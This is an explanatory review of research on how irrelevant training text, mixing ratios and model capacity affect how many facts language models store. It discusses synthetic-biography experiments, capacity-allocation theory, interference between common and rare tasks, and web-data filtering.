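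Training first ran until each useful person had appeared 100 times. With 200,000 useful people, that takes 20 million useful paragraphs, and the mixture adds 140 million irrelevant ones. The mixed run is therefore eight times as long as training on the useful biographies alone, but each useful fact appears equally often in both. If the model knows less after the mixed run, the irrelevant text is the cause.

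Allen-Zhu and Li checked whether the twentyfold loss had a simpler explanation. In the main runs, each 512-token window of training text held either only useful or only irrelevant biographies, but mixing both kinds in the same window gave similar results. They also tuned the runs with poor results more thoroughly than the others, trying up to five learning rates and using smaller batches so that the model received more updates. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore unlikely to have caused the loss.

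### Losses at 100 to 1,000 exposures

Longer training recovered much of the missing knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the mixed runs with 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures to each useful person and found that capacity fell by factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.3. These losses, like the one in the original runs, are relative to clean training with only 100 exposures, even at 1,000 exposures. The 2025 conference version of *Physics of Language Models* keeps the same figures and baseline.

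A model trained on clean data stores about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and 2 bits after 1,000. A model that saw each useful fact 1,000 times in the mixture stored about 0.77 bits per parameter, which is 1.3 times less than the clean model with 100 exposures and about 2.6 times less than the clean model with 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li do not report the 2.6 figure, which is calculated from their rounded ratios, but it measures the harm better because it compares models that saw the useful facts equally often.

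| Exposures to each useful fact | Reported loss, against 100 clean exposures | Bits per parameter (calculated) | Loss against equal clean exposures (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times | 0.05 | 20 times |
| 300 | 3 times | 0.33 | 3 to 6 times |
| 600 | 1.5 times | 0.67 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times | 0.77 | 2.6 times |

The middle rows show ranges because the study has no clean runs at 300 or 600 exposures. Clean capacity at those exposure counts is presumably between 1 and 2 bits per parameter.

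At 0.05 bits per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters holds 2.5 million bits about the people in the useful data. If there are a million people, that is 2.5 bits each, enough to narrow a person's university from 300 possibilities to about 50 if the model stores nothing else about them. After training without the irrelevant text, with the same number of exposures, the model would hold about 50 bits per person, which is nearly all the information the data contains about them.

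The recovery is also expensive. With 1,000 exposures, the mixed run needs 80 times as many tokens as clean training with 100, and it still stores less. (An appendix to the study puts the ratio at 48, but that is the correct figure for 600 exposures. The caption of the results figure gives 80.)

A small part of the measured drop in capacity may come from the scoring. The capacity formula includes how well the model predicts the names of useful people. Only one biography in eight in the mixture is about a useful person, so even a perfect model would give each of their names an eighth of the probability it has in clean training. This adds 3 bits to the loss on each name. For 200,000 people, that is about 5 per cent of the 57 bits each person contributes, which is too little to explain a factor of 20 or even 2.6.

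### Irrelevant text that repeats does no harm

Allen-Zhu and Li then drew the irrelevant biographies from only 1,000 people instead of 100 million, keeping the mixing ratio at one eighth and the useful exposures at 100. This imitates facts that appear many times on the web, such as that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. The capacity for useful knowledge was the same as in training without irrelevant text.

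Both mixtures use the same templates and make training eight times as long. With 200,000 useful people, both also put an average of 1.6 million paragraphs between one biography of Anya and the next, compared with 200,000 in clean training. So neither the low share of useful text nor the longer gap between exposures is enough to cause the loss.

The two mixtures differ in how much there is to learn from the irrelevant text. The 1,000 repeated people amount to about 65,000 bits. With 200,000 useful people, each repeated person appears 140,000 times, so the model soon memorises all 1,000. After that, it can predict everything in one of their biographies except whose it will be, which takes about 10 bits to specify.

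The attributes of the 100 million people amount to about 4.8 billion bits, more than four times what the largest model in the clean experiments, with 500 million parameters, could hold at 2 bits per parameter. The model therefore predicts nearly every irrelevant biography poorly. The name adds at least 27 bits to the loss and the attributes add another 48, however long training lasts, unless the model starts to memorise these people as well. Each of these biographies changes the weights to favour details that the model will seldom or never need again.

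A 2026 study of rare tasks suggests how such changes could slow the learning of useful facts. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained small networks on 32 regression tasks (predicting numbers from other numbers), some of which appeared far more often than others. They proved that the combined update from the frequent tasks has a size of at most

2 · √(λ · δ)

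where δ is the part of the frequent tasks that the network has not yet captured and λ is the weight of their most important feature. Once the network has learned the frequent tasks, δ is small, the updates from them are weak, and they no longer overwrite what the network has picked up about a rare task. While δ is large, the network can learn a little about the rare task each time it appears and lose it again before the next time.

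To test this, they withheld a rare task for a number of steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks improved at each of these batches and then fell back almost to zero. Wide networks kept more of the gain and built on it. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters behaved similarly when trained on ordinary text with an invented task mixed in. The longer the gap between batches of examples, the worse they did on the task.

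Interference fits the biography results well. A model quickly learns 1,000 repeated people, and their biographies then barely change the weights. It never finishes learning 100 million people, so their biographies keep changing the weights until training ends. But Huang and colleagues did not test biographies. Their tasks follow rules that a network can learn from many examples, whereas a random birthday follows no rule and an irrelevant person may appear only once. Interference is therefore a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of the contrast.

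### How often does each irrelevant person appear?

Allen-Zhu and Li say their models learned a negligible amount from the irrelevant biographies. As evidence, they note in a footnote that each irrelevant person appears on average 0.2 times when there are 200,000 useful people and 0.05 times when there are 50,000.

Both figures are too low by a factor of seven. With 200,000 useful people and 100 exposures, the training text contains 20 million useful biographies. Dividing 20 million by the 100 million irrelevant people gives 0.2, the number in the footnote. But the mixture contains seven irrelevant biographies for every useful one, so the correct number to divide is 140 million, and each irrelevant person appears 1.4 times on average. In general, the number of appearances is

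7 · N · E / 100,000,000

where N is the number of useful people and E the number of exposures each of them receives. With 50,000 useful people and 100 exposures, the result is 0.35 rather than 0.05.

The correction hardly affects the argument for these short runs, because a model can recall almost nothing after one or two exposures, as the experiments on single facts showed. The longer and larger runs are less clear. Each irrelevant person appears on average 7 times in the run with a million useful people at 100 exposures, 14 times with 200,000 useful people at 1,000 exposures, and 21 times with 500,000 useful people at 600 exposures. These counts are still small, but the irrelevant people no longer appear just once.

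A negligible amount of information per person can add up to a large total. One per cent of the information about 100 million irrelevant people is 48 million bits, while all the information about 200,000 useful people is about 11 million. A model with 10 million parameters can store about 20 million bits, so an average of a tenth of a bit about each irrelevant person would fill half its capacity. No test of recall would detect a tenth of a bit about one person. Applying the capacity formula to the irrelevant people could reveal the total, but the study reports no such measurement.

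### Is the knowledge lost, or does the model learn it more slowly?

In its summary, the study describes irrelevant data as reducing a model's capacity, but in its detailed results it describes the effect as slower learning.

The recovery is strong evidence that the low retention at 100 exposures was due to slow learning. Between 100 and 1,000 exposures, the knowledge stored in the mixed runs rose about fifteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.77 bits per parameter, while in clean training it only doubled. The mixture stayed the same, so the models also processed ten times as much irrelevant text. If that text had already filled the parameters at 100 exposures, the models could not have stored the additional useful facts.

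It is much less clear whether a mixed run would ever reach 2 bits per parameter. Going from 300 to 600 exposures added about 0.33 bits, and going from 600 to 1,000 added only about 0.1. Lu and colleagues found that fact capacity approaches its limit along an exponential curve. Such a curve fitted to the last three mixed results levels off at about 0.8 bits, which would mean that the irrelevant text had lowered the limit by more than half. This is weak evidence, because the curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to three rounded numbers from runs with different settings.

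Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately put less effort into tuning the runs that gave better results, including the one with 1,000 exposures. For that run, they chose from only two learning rates and used larger batches. Better tuning might have brought its result closer to 2 bits per parameter, so the measured ceiling may be too low.

There is also reason to expect a real ceiling below 2 bits in very long runs, because the irrelevant people appear more often as exposures to the useful ones increase. With 200,000 useful people, each irrelevant person would reach 100 appearances when the useful people had reached about 7,000. Clean models store a good deal after 100 exposures, so by then the model might well be memorising irrelevant people too, and there are far more of them than it can hold. Longer training would then no longer make up for slow learning, because the irrelevant people would also take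 up space in the model.

The study measured what the models knew at the end of training, so its totals don't show whether the models forgot facts they had learned. A model with 0.05 bits per parameter may have failed to learn most of the useful facts, or it may have learned many of them briefly and lost them before the next exposure, as the narrow networks of Huang and colleagues did. Tracking individual facts through a mixed run, as Chang and colleagues tracked their invented passages, would show which happened.

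With 200,000 useful people and 1,000 exposures, the listed batch size was 192 windows for the clean run and 1,536 for the mixed run, eight times as many. Each update in the mixed run therefore contained an average of 192 useful windows, the same as in the clean run, and 1,344 irrelevant ones. About the same number of updates separated two exposures to the same fact in both runs, yet the mixed run stored less than half as much. This suggests that, at least in this run, irrelevant text reduced storage by sharing updates with useful facts, not by adding more updates between exposures.

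### Irrelevant details inside useful biographies

Irrelevant text can also appear in the same paragraph as the facts. When LLaMA2 wrote its 40 versions of each biography, it added details, usually different ones each time and sometimes false. Larger models trained on these versions had a slightly lower capacity ratio, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the added details taking up some of the capacity. The ratio fell further in smaller models, perhaps because they had difficulty with the more varied English.

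The dataset for a million people takes up 22 gigabytes, or about 550 characters per biography, compared with about 330 for the template biography of Anya. Some of the added text is wordier prose rather than irrelevant detail.

The loss was much smaller here than in the mixture, but the conditions were also much milder. The useful facts still made up a large part of the text, and every paragraph repeated them. The set of irrelevant details was limited, and each invented detail appeared 25 times, once in every pass over the 40 versions. The result is also for 1,000 exposures, by which point the mixed runs had recovered most of their early losses, so it doesn't show how much the added details would slow learning at 100 exposures.

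The rewritten biographies also differ from the templates in vocabulary, sentence structure and length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added details. A cleaner test would have LLaMA2 write the same paragraphs with and without those details.

### How far do the results apply?

The irrelevant biographies are an unusually difficult kind of irrelevant text because they look exactly like the useful ones, so the model can distinguish them only by the person described. Real web pages, by contrast, often differ from encyclopedia articles in style, layout and subject. When Allen-Zhu and Li added a marker to the start of every useful biography, the model recovered most of the lost capacity, which suggests that the resemblance causes much of the reduction.

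The useful and irrelevant sets of people may share names, since there are only 160 million possible names and the irrelevant set uses 100 million of them. If the program drew the two sets independently, about 62 per cent of the useful people would have a namesake in the irrelevant set with different attributes. The study does not report whether it excluded such cases. The direct effect would be small, because Anya's own biography would still appear about 70 times as often as her namesake's with 200,000 useful people, and 14 times as often with a million.

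The irrelevant text is also much less predictable than most web text. A random biography contains about 48 bits of unguessable attributes in some 54 words, whereas much of what a model learns from web text, such as grammar and common knowledge, also helps with other text. The opposite case, 1,000 people repeated tens of thousands of times, is just as artificial. Allen-Zhu and Li tested nothing between 1,000 and 100 million people, so their results do not show how much repetition makes irrelevant text harmless. A test with a million irrelevant people would help to fill this gap. With 200,000 useful people seen 100 times each, every irrelevant person would appear 140 times, often enough for the model to learn them and use capacity that could have held facts about the useful people.

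The effect of irrelevant text may also depend on how the data is formatted. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* excludes irrelevant data from its comparison of network designs because, according to the paper, such data introduces random effects that can depend heavily on the format of the rare samples.

The models were small, particularly in the long runs. To save computation, Allen-Zhu and Li limited the runs with 1,000 exposures to 200,000 people in the useful data. Information about those people totals about 11 million bits, which a model with 6 million parameters could store after clean training. The 1.3-fold loss, which is the main evidence that long training recovers most of the lost capacity, therefore comes from datasets that all but very small models could store in full. Huang and colleagues found weaker interference in their larger models, so the effect of irrelevant text could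 well be smaller in a model with billions of parameters.

Finally, useful text made up one eighth of every mixture, so the results cannot show whether the loss grows steadily or sets in suddenly as useful text becomes rarer. They also cannot show whether longer training works at lower ratios. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies with real web text and found that below a critical ratio, even much longer training barely helped.

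## Why would a model with spare capacity leave useful facts unlearned?

A model can have room for every useful fact and still learn almost none of them, because learning other text may reduce the loss more for the same amount of capacity. Gu and colleagues developed this idea into a theory and tested it on mixtures of synthetic biographies and web text.

Their experiments trained 70-million-parameter models on data that included biographies of 320,000 people, each with five random attributes like those in bioS. The attributes come to about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits in total, while a model of this size could hold about 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. When biographies made up 80 per cent of the training tokens, the model completed 87 per cent of the facts correctly. At 20 per cent, it completed only 0.5 per cent correctly, barely better than random guessing, even though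 each person appeared about 400 times in each run.

### Packing a knapsack

Gu and colleagues treat a fully trained model as the best possible predictor that holds at most M bits of information about its data. Such a model uses each bit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most, and leaves out knowledge that would lower the loss too little per bit.

Their first theorem covers training on facts alone. Suppose the data contains random facts worth H bits in total, and each fact accounts for the same share p of the model's predictions. The lowest loss that a model with capacity M can reach is

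F(M) = C + p · max(H − M, 0)

where C is the loss that would remain with unlimited capacity. A model that holds M bits still lacks H − M bits, and each missing bit costs p. Every extra bit of capacity is therefore worth the same until the model knows everything, which agrees with the steady growth of knowledge with model size in clean training.

The second theorem adds web text. Let r be the mixing ratio, and suppose that the facts and the web text have no information in common. If the model spends m bits on facts and the other M − m on web text, its total loss is

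r · F₁(m) + (1 − r) · F₂(M − m)

where F₁ and F₂ are the lowest losses it can reach on each kind of text. Moving one bit from web text to facts gains r·p. It costs (1 − r)·s(M), where s(M) is the amount by which the last bit of capacity lowers the web loss. This amount shrinks as M grows, because the most valuable patterns come first. While the cost exceeds the gain, the best choice is to spend nothing on facts.

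Let M₀ be the capacity at which gain and cost are equal, so that s(M₀) = r·p / (1 − r). The theorem then has two parts:

- If M ≤ M₀, the loss on the facts is the same as for a model that knows none of them.
- If M ≥ M₀ + H, the model knows all of them.

Between these two sizes, the model stores M − M₀ bits of fact. (The full theorem also covers web losses whose slope is constant over some range of M or drops suddenly.) The threshold M₀ depends on how often each fact appears and on how much extra capacity reduces the loss on web text, and it can be many times larger than H. A model can therefore leave a set of facts unlearned even when they would fill only a small part of its capacity.

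A larger model should therefore not give every kind of text proportionally more capacity. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to real training data and infers, from losses on mathematical and knowledge-rich text, that the capacity devoted to each does not grow in proportion to model size.

### The critical size, ratio and frequency

To predict where the threshold lies, Gu and colleagues assume that web loss follows a power law:

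F₂(M) = C₂ + A · M^(−α)

Here A and α are positive constants and C₂ is the loss no model can remove. Measured losses usually have this shape. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a reason: if the skills and facts in a body of text have power-law frequencies, each increase in capacity goes to rarer and less valuable ones.

The slope of this curve gives s(M) = α · A · M^(−α−1). Setting it equal to r·p / (1 − r) and solving for M gives the critical capacity:

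M₀ = [α · A · (1 − r) / (r · p)]^(1/(α+1))

When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the formula reduces to three proportionalities:

- critical model size ∝ (1 / (r·p))^(1/(α+1))
- critical mixing ratio ∝ 1 / (p · M^(α+1))
- threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The threshold frequency is how often a fact must occur in the whole training mixture before a model of a given size learns it. It equals r·p at the critical point, so the mixing ratio matters only because it changes how often each fact occurs.

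Gu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.283 by fitting their models' losses on web text. With this value, halving the share of useful text raises the critical model size by a factor of 2^(1/1.283), or about 1.7. Doubling a model's capacity lowers the threshold frequency by a factor of 2^1.283, or about 2.4, and a tenfold increase lowers it by a factor of about 19. At high mixing ratios the factor 1 − r also matters, so reducing the ratio from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the critical size by a factor of about 2.1 rather than 1.7.

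### Sudden gains in the experiments

For the main experiments, Gu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters from scratch, following the design of Pythia, a family of open research models. The web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They counted a fact as memorised only if the model completed a sentence with exactly the right value.

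At a fixed mixing ratio, accuracy stayed near zero as model size increased, then rose rapidly to more than 60 per cent. At higher ratios, the rise occurred in smaller models. For models with 70 million parameters, accuracy varied with the ratio as follows, averaged over three runs of 32 billion tokens each.

| Share of biographies in training | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
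| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The change was sharper for 410-million-parameter models trained on biographies of 1.28 million people. Their accuracy was near zero at a ratio of 0.3 and about 80 per cent at 0.4. The loss on these biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump in accuracy is not just an effect of counting only exact answers. The jump persisted when Gu and colleagues varied the batch size, the learning rate and its schedule.

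The rise in the table is nevertheless more gradual than the theory predicts. A fully trained model with 140 million bits of capacity and 15 million bits of facts to learn should go from knowing none of the facts to knowing all of them as the ratio rises from 0.25 to about 0.28. Less of that capacity may be usable, because many of a small model's parameters are in its embedding table, but even with only 40 million usable bits the model should know all the facts at a ratio of about 0.38. Measured accuracy was still 58 per cent at 0.45.

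The model left facts unlearned partly because 32 billion tokens of training were too few. At a ratio r of 0.3, the 70-million-parameter model completed 7 per cent of the facts after 32 billion tokens, but reached 40 per cent with longer training. For ratios between 0.3 and 0.55, the training time needed for 40 per cent accuracy grew roughly as r^(−3.8). At that rate, halving the ratio requires about 14 times as much training and 7 times as many exposures to each fact. The time grew even faster at lower ratios, but the exact curve is uncertain because these runs stopped at 256 billion tokens.

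At a ratio of 0.2, training longer did not help. Gu and colleagues extended one 70-million-parameter run to 512 billion tokens, so each person appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy remained near zero. They also trained a 410-million-parameter model four times longer, and it still learned almost nothing, but this is weaker evidence because each person appeared only about 200 times.

After the same number of exposures, Gu and colleagues' models had learned far more at a ratio of 0.8 than at 0.2, and at 0.4 they fell in between, with 40 per cent of the facts correct. These results count against the idea that a model only needs to see enough examples. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) describes a threshold of that kind, in which learning of rare knowledge plateaus and then improves once enough samples have accumulated. On that account, halving the knowledge's share of the data would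 only double the training time, and models with the same number of exposures would learn the same amount at any ratio.

Capacity allocation cannot explain every observed jump, however. Sudden gains also appeared in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively. The 6.9-billion-parameter model could hold about 14 billion bits, and the 10,000 biographies in its data contained less than half a million bits. With about one training token for every seven parameters, it was also far from the fully trained state that the theory assumes. Something about the speed or order of learning must have produced those jumps.

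The theory is equally hard to apply to finding the slope of a line or the largest number in a list, two calculation tasks on which Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds. Models learned to solve new problems, so they had learned a procedure and not just the training examples. Nobody knows how many bits such a procedure takes up in the weights, so its value per bit is also unknown.

### How the threshold frequency changes with size

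To measure the threshold frequency directly, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 synthetic people into 100 groups of 100. The groups appeared at rates that followed a power law, and the biographies together made up 1 per cent of the training text. For each model, the researchers went from the most common group to the rarest and recorded the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80 per cent.

This threshold fell in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicts a power of 1.283, one more than the exponent for web loss. Doubling a model's size therefore let it learn facts 2.2 times as rare, compared with the predicted 2.4. The agreement is good, given that the predicted exponent came from web losses alone.

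The difference between the 70-million and 410-million-parameter runs fits the formula less well. The smaller model began to learn 320,000 people at ratios between 0.25 and 0.3, and the larger one began to learn 1.28 million people between 0.3 and 0.4. This implies that the larger model could learn people two to four times as rare, but the formula predicts nearly ten times as rare if capacity is proportional to the total number of parameters. Too little training probably explains some of the gap, because 32 billion tokens gave each of the 1.28 million people only 75 to 100 exposures near the threshold.

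For released models, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata. Counting how often each answer occurs in the models' training data is difficult, so they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page instead. They went through the questions from the most popular subjects to the least, and set each model's threshold at the popularity where its accuracy over all the questions so far fell below 60 per cent.

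Gu and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the popularity threshold against the logarithm of model size for three families of models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2). Within each family, the points generally fell along a straight line, but the slope differed between families. A line fitted to 30 models also predicted the results for the OLMo family well. Gu and colleagues then used that line to estimate the sizes of closed models, but the estimates were imprecise. The estimate for GPT-4, for example, was 514 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

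PopQA confirms that larger models know about more obscure subjects, but it is a much weaker test of capacity allocation, because page views only roughly indicate how often a fact occurs and almost any account of learning would predict a downward trend. The method also produces a threshold whether accuracy falls suddenly or gradually, so it provides no evidence of a jump.

### Why did longer training help in one experiment and not the other?

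In *Physics of Language Models*, longer training restored most of the knowledge capacity lost to irrelevant biographies, even though useful text made up only one eighth of the mixture. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, however, a share of one fifth was too small for the model to learn the useful facts.

The frequency of the useful facts does not explain the difference. A given person appears once in every 1.6 million biography-lengths of text, whether the useful data covers 200,000 people and makes up one eighth of the text or covers 320,000 and makes up one fifth.

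Model size does not explain it either. The information about the 200,000 people in the longest 2024 runs totals about 11 million bits, so a model that stored 0.77 bits per parameter had at most about 15 million parameters. That is far fewer than the 70 million in the model that failed to learn from the mixture with web text.

Allen-Zhu and Li's scoring method gives credit for partial knowledge, while Gu and colleagues' does not. But if the 70-million-parameter model had stored just 0.05 bits per parameter, the worst result in the 2024 mixtures, it would have held about 11 bits per person. Spread evenly over the five attributes, that would raise its accuracy on the 100 possible majors from 1 per cent to more than 4 per cent, whereas the measured accuracy at a ratio of 0.2 was 1.1 per cent.

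A more likely explanation is how much storing the competing text lowers the loss. In the 2024 mixture, each of the 200,000 useful people appeared about 70 times as often as each of the 100 million irrelevant ones. Using a bit to store facts about a useful person therefore lowered the loss about 70 times as much. A fully trained model should store the useful people first, so the theory predicts no barrier to learning them. Any useful facts still unlearned after 100 exposures would be due to slow learning, which more training can overcome.

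A bit of capacity improves a model's predictions much more when it is used for patterns in web text than when it is used for the useful facts. A spelling rule, a grammatical pattern or a common phrase helps on a huge number of pages, and a small model never runs out of such patterns to learn. The same reasoning explains why constantly repeated biographies of 1,000 people did no harm in the 2024 experiments, since they were well worth learning but took up very little capacity.

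Capacity allocation can therefore explain both results, although they come from different teams using different models and data. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same useful biographies, one with web text mixed in and the other with the same number of tokens of random biographies. If the value of the competing text matters, the model should learn the useful biographies alongside the random ones but not alongside the web text, after the same number of exposures.

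The mixtures also differed in how much of their text let the model practise connecting a name with its attributes. Every paragraph in the 2024 mixture was a biography and gave this practice, but most web text does not. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues' model did about as well on each attribute as it would have by guessing from the list of possible answers. Models perform at the same level during the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues described, before the attention layers have learned to find the name.

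*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) provides some evidence that such attention mechanisms can have a threshold of their own. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text, which can teach a model to continue a sequence from earlier in the text. The model developed this ability in all ten runs above a certain concentration of these passages and in none of the twelve below it. These experiments concern a copying mechanism, not stored facts. But if recall has a similar minimum, a model could fail to learn facts below some mixing ratio even with ample spare capacity.

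### Interference between common and rare tasks

Huang and colleagues focus on training. All of their small networks could represent each regression task, but the narrow ones learned only the more common tasks.

The best possible network with N hidden units provably keeps the N most useful features. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. The network keeps a feature for a rare task only if that task's most useful feature is more useful than the least useful feature it would otherwise keep for the common tasks.

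This rule is also a form of capacity allocation, and it leads to the same power law. If the remaining loss on common tasks falls as N^(−α), the usefulness of the Nth feature falls as N^(−α−1). The minimum frequency at which a rare task is learned falls at the same rate, as in Gu and colleagues' formula. The measured exponent of 1.152 is consistent with both accounts, so it can't distinguish between them.

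The new element in Huang and colleagues' account is interference, which they illustrate with a single hidden unit shared by a common task and a rare one. An example of the rare task moves the unit a small distance towards that task. Each example of the common task then moves it back. After G common examples, the remaining progress is approximately

θ_G ≈ θ₀ · e^(−2ηG)

where θ₀ is the progress just after the rare example and η is the learning rate. If the gap is long, almost nothing remains when the next rare example arrives. With two units, one can specialise in each task and the conflict disappears.

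Longer training did not overcome interference in these experiments. When Huang and colleagues extended six of their runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the networks still did not learn the tasks they had failed to learn earlier. Long training without progress, as in Gu and colleagues' run with 3,000 exposures, therefore does not by itself show which account is right.

In language models, the effect of size depended on how rare the task was. Huang and colleagues inserted an invented comparison task into ordinary text, with three-token examples in which the third token indicated which of the first two ranked higher. When the task was fairly frequent, models of different sizes with the same general language loss had about the same loss on the task, and larger models only reached those losses sooner. When the task appeared about once per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on it one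 after another, each at a higher loss than the larger models reached.

They also compared the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the inserted task. A similarity of zero means ordinary text neither improves nor worsens performance on the task. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the average similarity was almost exactly zero and varied by about 0.02. In a 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09, so ordinary text kept moving the relevant weights back and forth.

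This is direct evidence of interference in language models, but the inserted tasks follow rules, and nobody has made the same measurement for random facts. Huang and colleagues also did not test heavily overtrained models, such as the 70-million-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens. They see their explanation as complementing others about what a model can represent or how efficiently it uses data.

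Other work also suggests that spare capacity alone is not enough for a model to learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, cites earlier findings that models memorise text most readily about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training. They have more unused capacity earlier, but may not yet know enough about language to use it.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

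The lowest-loss model of a given size might leave the facts out, or it might include them but training fails to find that model. To test which is true, researchers could train a 70-million-parameter model on 80 per cent biographies until it had learned the facts about most of the people, then continue at 20 per cent for as long as the run that failed. If the lowest-loss model leaves the facts out, the trained model should gradually lose them and end with almost none. If the trained model keeps them, the obstacle in the failed run was learning them in the first place.

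Another approach is to measure whether learning the facts displaces anything. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this with English and Spanish. They trained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then taught both more Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on earlier text. The first model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second was so close to full that any improvement in one language made it worse at the other.

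The same method would work for biographies. If a model that failed to learn the facts can later learn them while its predictions on web text stay fixed, it had usable space, and capacity allocation is the wrong explanation. The model trained on 512 billion tokens, about 7,300 per parameter, may well have been nearly full. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on only one billion tokens and almost certainly had space left.

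Existing measurements of web loss are too coarse to settle the matter. In one run with 410 million parameters, 640,000 people and a ratio of 0.2, the model completed 37 per cent of the facts. Those facts amount to about 11 million bits, or 1.3 per cent of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. According to the power law, giving up this much capacity should raise the part of the web loss that depends on model size by only 0.4 per cent. Gu and colleagues measured a web loss of 2.688 both in this run and in one with 800,000 people, where the model completed about 1 per cent of the facts.

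If the allocation theory is right, only a fact's overall frequency matters, so the spacing of its examples should make no difference. Huang and colleagues' results contradict this for rare tasks, which models learned less well when the same number of examples arrived in widely separated batches. Gu and colleagues' batch-size experiments seem to support the theory. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates between two appearances of the same person, but it barely changed what the models learned. However, the amount of web text between those appearances stays the same, so interference might be just as strong. A better experiment would keep the batch size and total exposures fixed, and vary only how closely each person's biographies follow one another.

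Finally, researchers could test whether the model is stuck before it learns to recall facts. Zucchet and colleagues removed the plateau by using attention patterns borrowed from another model. If the same method let a 70-million-parameter model learn biographies at a ratio of 0.2, the cause would be a missing recall mechanism and not a shortage of capacity.

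## Does irrelevant text harm models trained on real web data?

Web pages that developers normally filter out can improve a language model if the model is large enough and trains for long enough. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reached this conclusion by comparing filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl. This does not necessarily contradict the biography experiments, in which irrelevant text cut stored knowledge by a factor of up to 20. The paper measured average loss on ordinary text, which is a poor guide to how many rare facts a model holds.

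### Filtered and unfiltered web pages

Developers usually train on a small part of Common Crawl, after running programs that remove pages likely to be useless. Mohri and colleagues asked whether such filters would still help if computation were free. They defined the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that any model can reach on it:

L*(D) = minimum over M and N of ℓ(D, M, N)

Here M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training steps and ℓ is the trained model's loss on test text. To approximate the minimum, they trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for widely varying numbers of steps, until the loss levelled off or they ran out of computing time.

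The main comparison uses a random sample of about 670 million tokens and five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Those without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Those that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass all three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
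| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that remain after removing duplicates and pages with low quality scores | 2.1% |

The unfiltered sample contains everything in the filtered versions, so a filter can help only by removing harmful text or by training the model on the better pages more often in the same number of steps.

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results after short training but the best with enough computation. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss with it than with any of the filtered versions, and larger models needed fewer steps to do so. The lowest loss, 3.37 nats, came from a model with a billion parameters, and still larger models would probably have improved on it. After 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the unfiltered sample, the 15-million-parameter model still did worse with that sample than with the four looser filters,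 and there was no sign that this would change.

The strictest filter leaves only about 14 million tokens, so a large model trained on them might do badly because it has too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text. Training on the unfiltered sample still gave better results, but that sample was still more than six times as large. The experiment compared a large amount of mixed text with a small amount of good text, so it does not show that the bad pages are harmless.

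*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effects of data quality and quantity. The team mixed filtered and unfiltered web text in five proportions and varied how often the models saw each page, while keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. Some models were ordinary (dense) ones with 80 million parameters, and others were mixture-of-experts models, which have more parameters but use only some of them for each token. When the number of repetitions was the same, a larger share of unfiltered text always gave a higher loss. But one pass over unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, because it avoided repeating the same pages.

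With fewer repetitions, filtered text can give better results than unfiltered text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat a single pass over an unfiltered set ten times as large. Filtering also helps when good text is plentiful. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection from the same sources.

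### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk text to their sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together in random order. For the second, they took additional web pages and shuffled the words on each page. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as original text, so only about a ninth of the training data was intact.

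The 15-million-parameter model did worse with either kind of junk, in any amount. The gap narrowed in larger models. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the most extreme one overtook the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The most extreme mixture remained behind at 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to overtake as well, and to do so sooner in the billion-parameter model.

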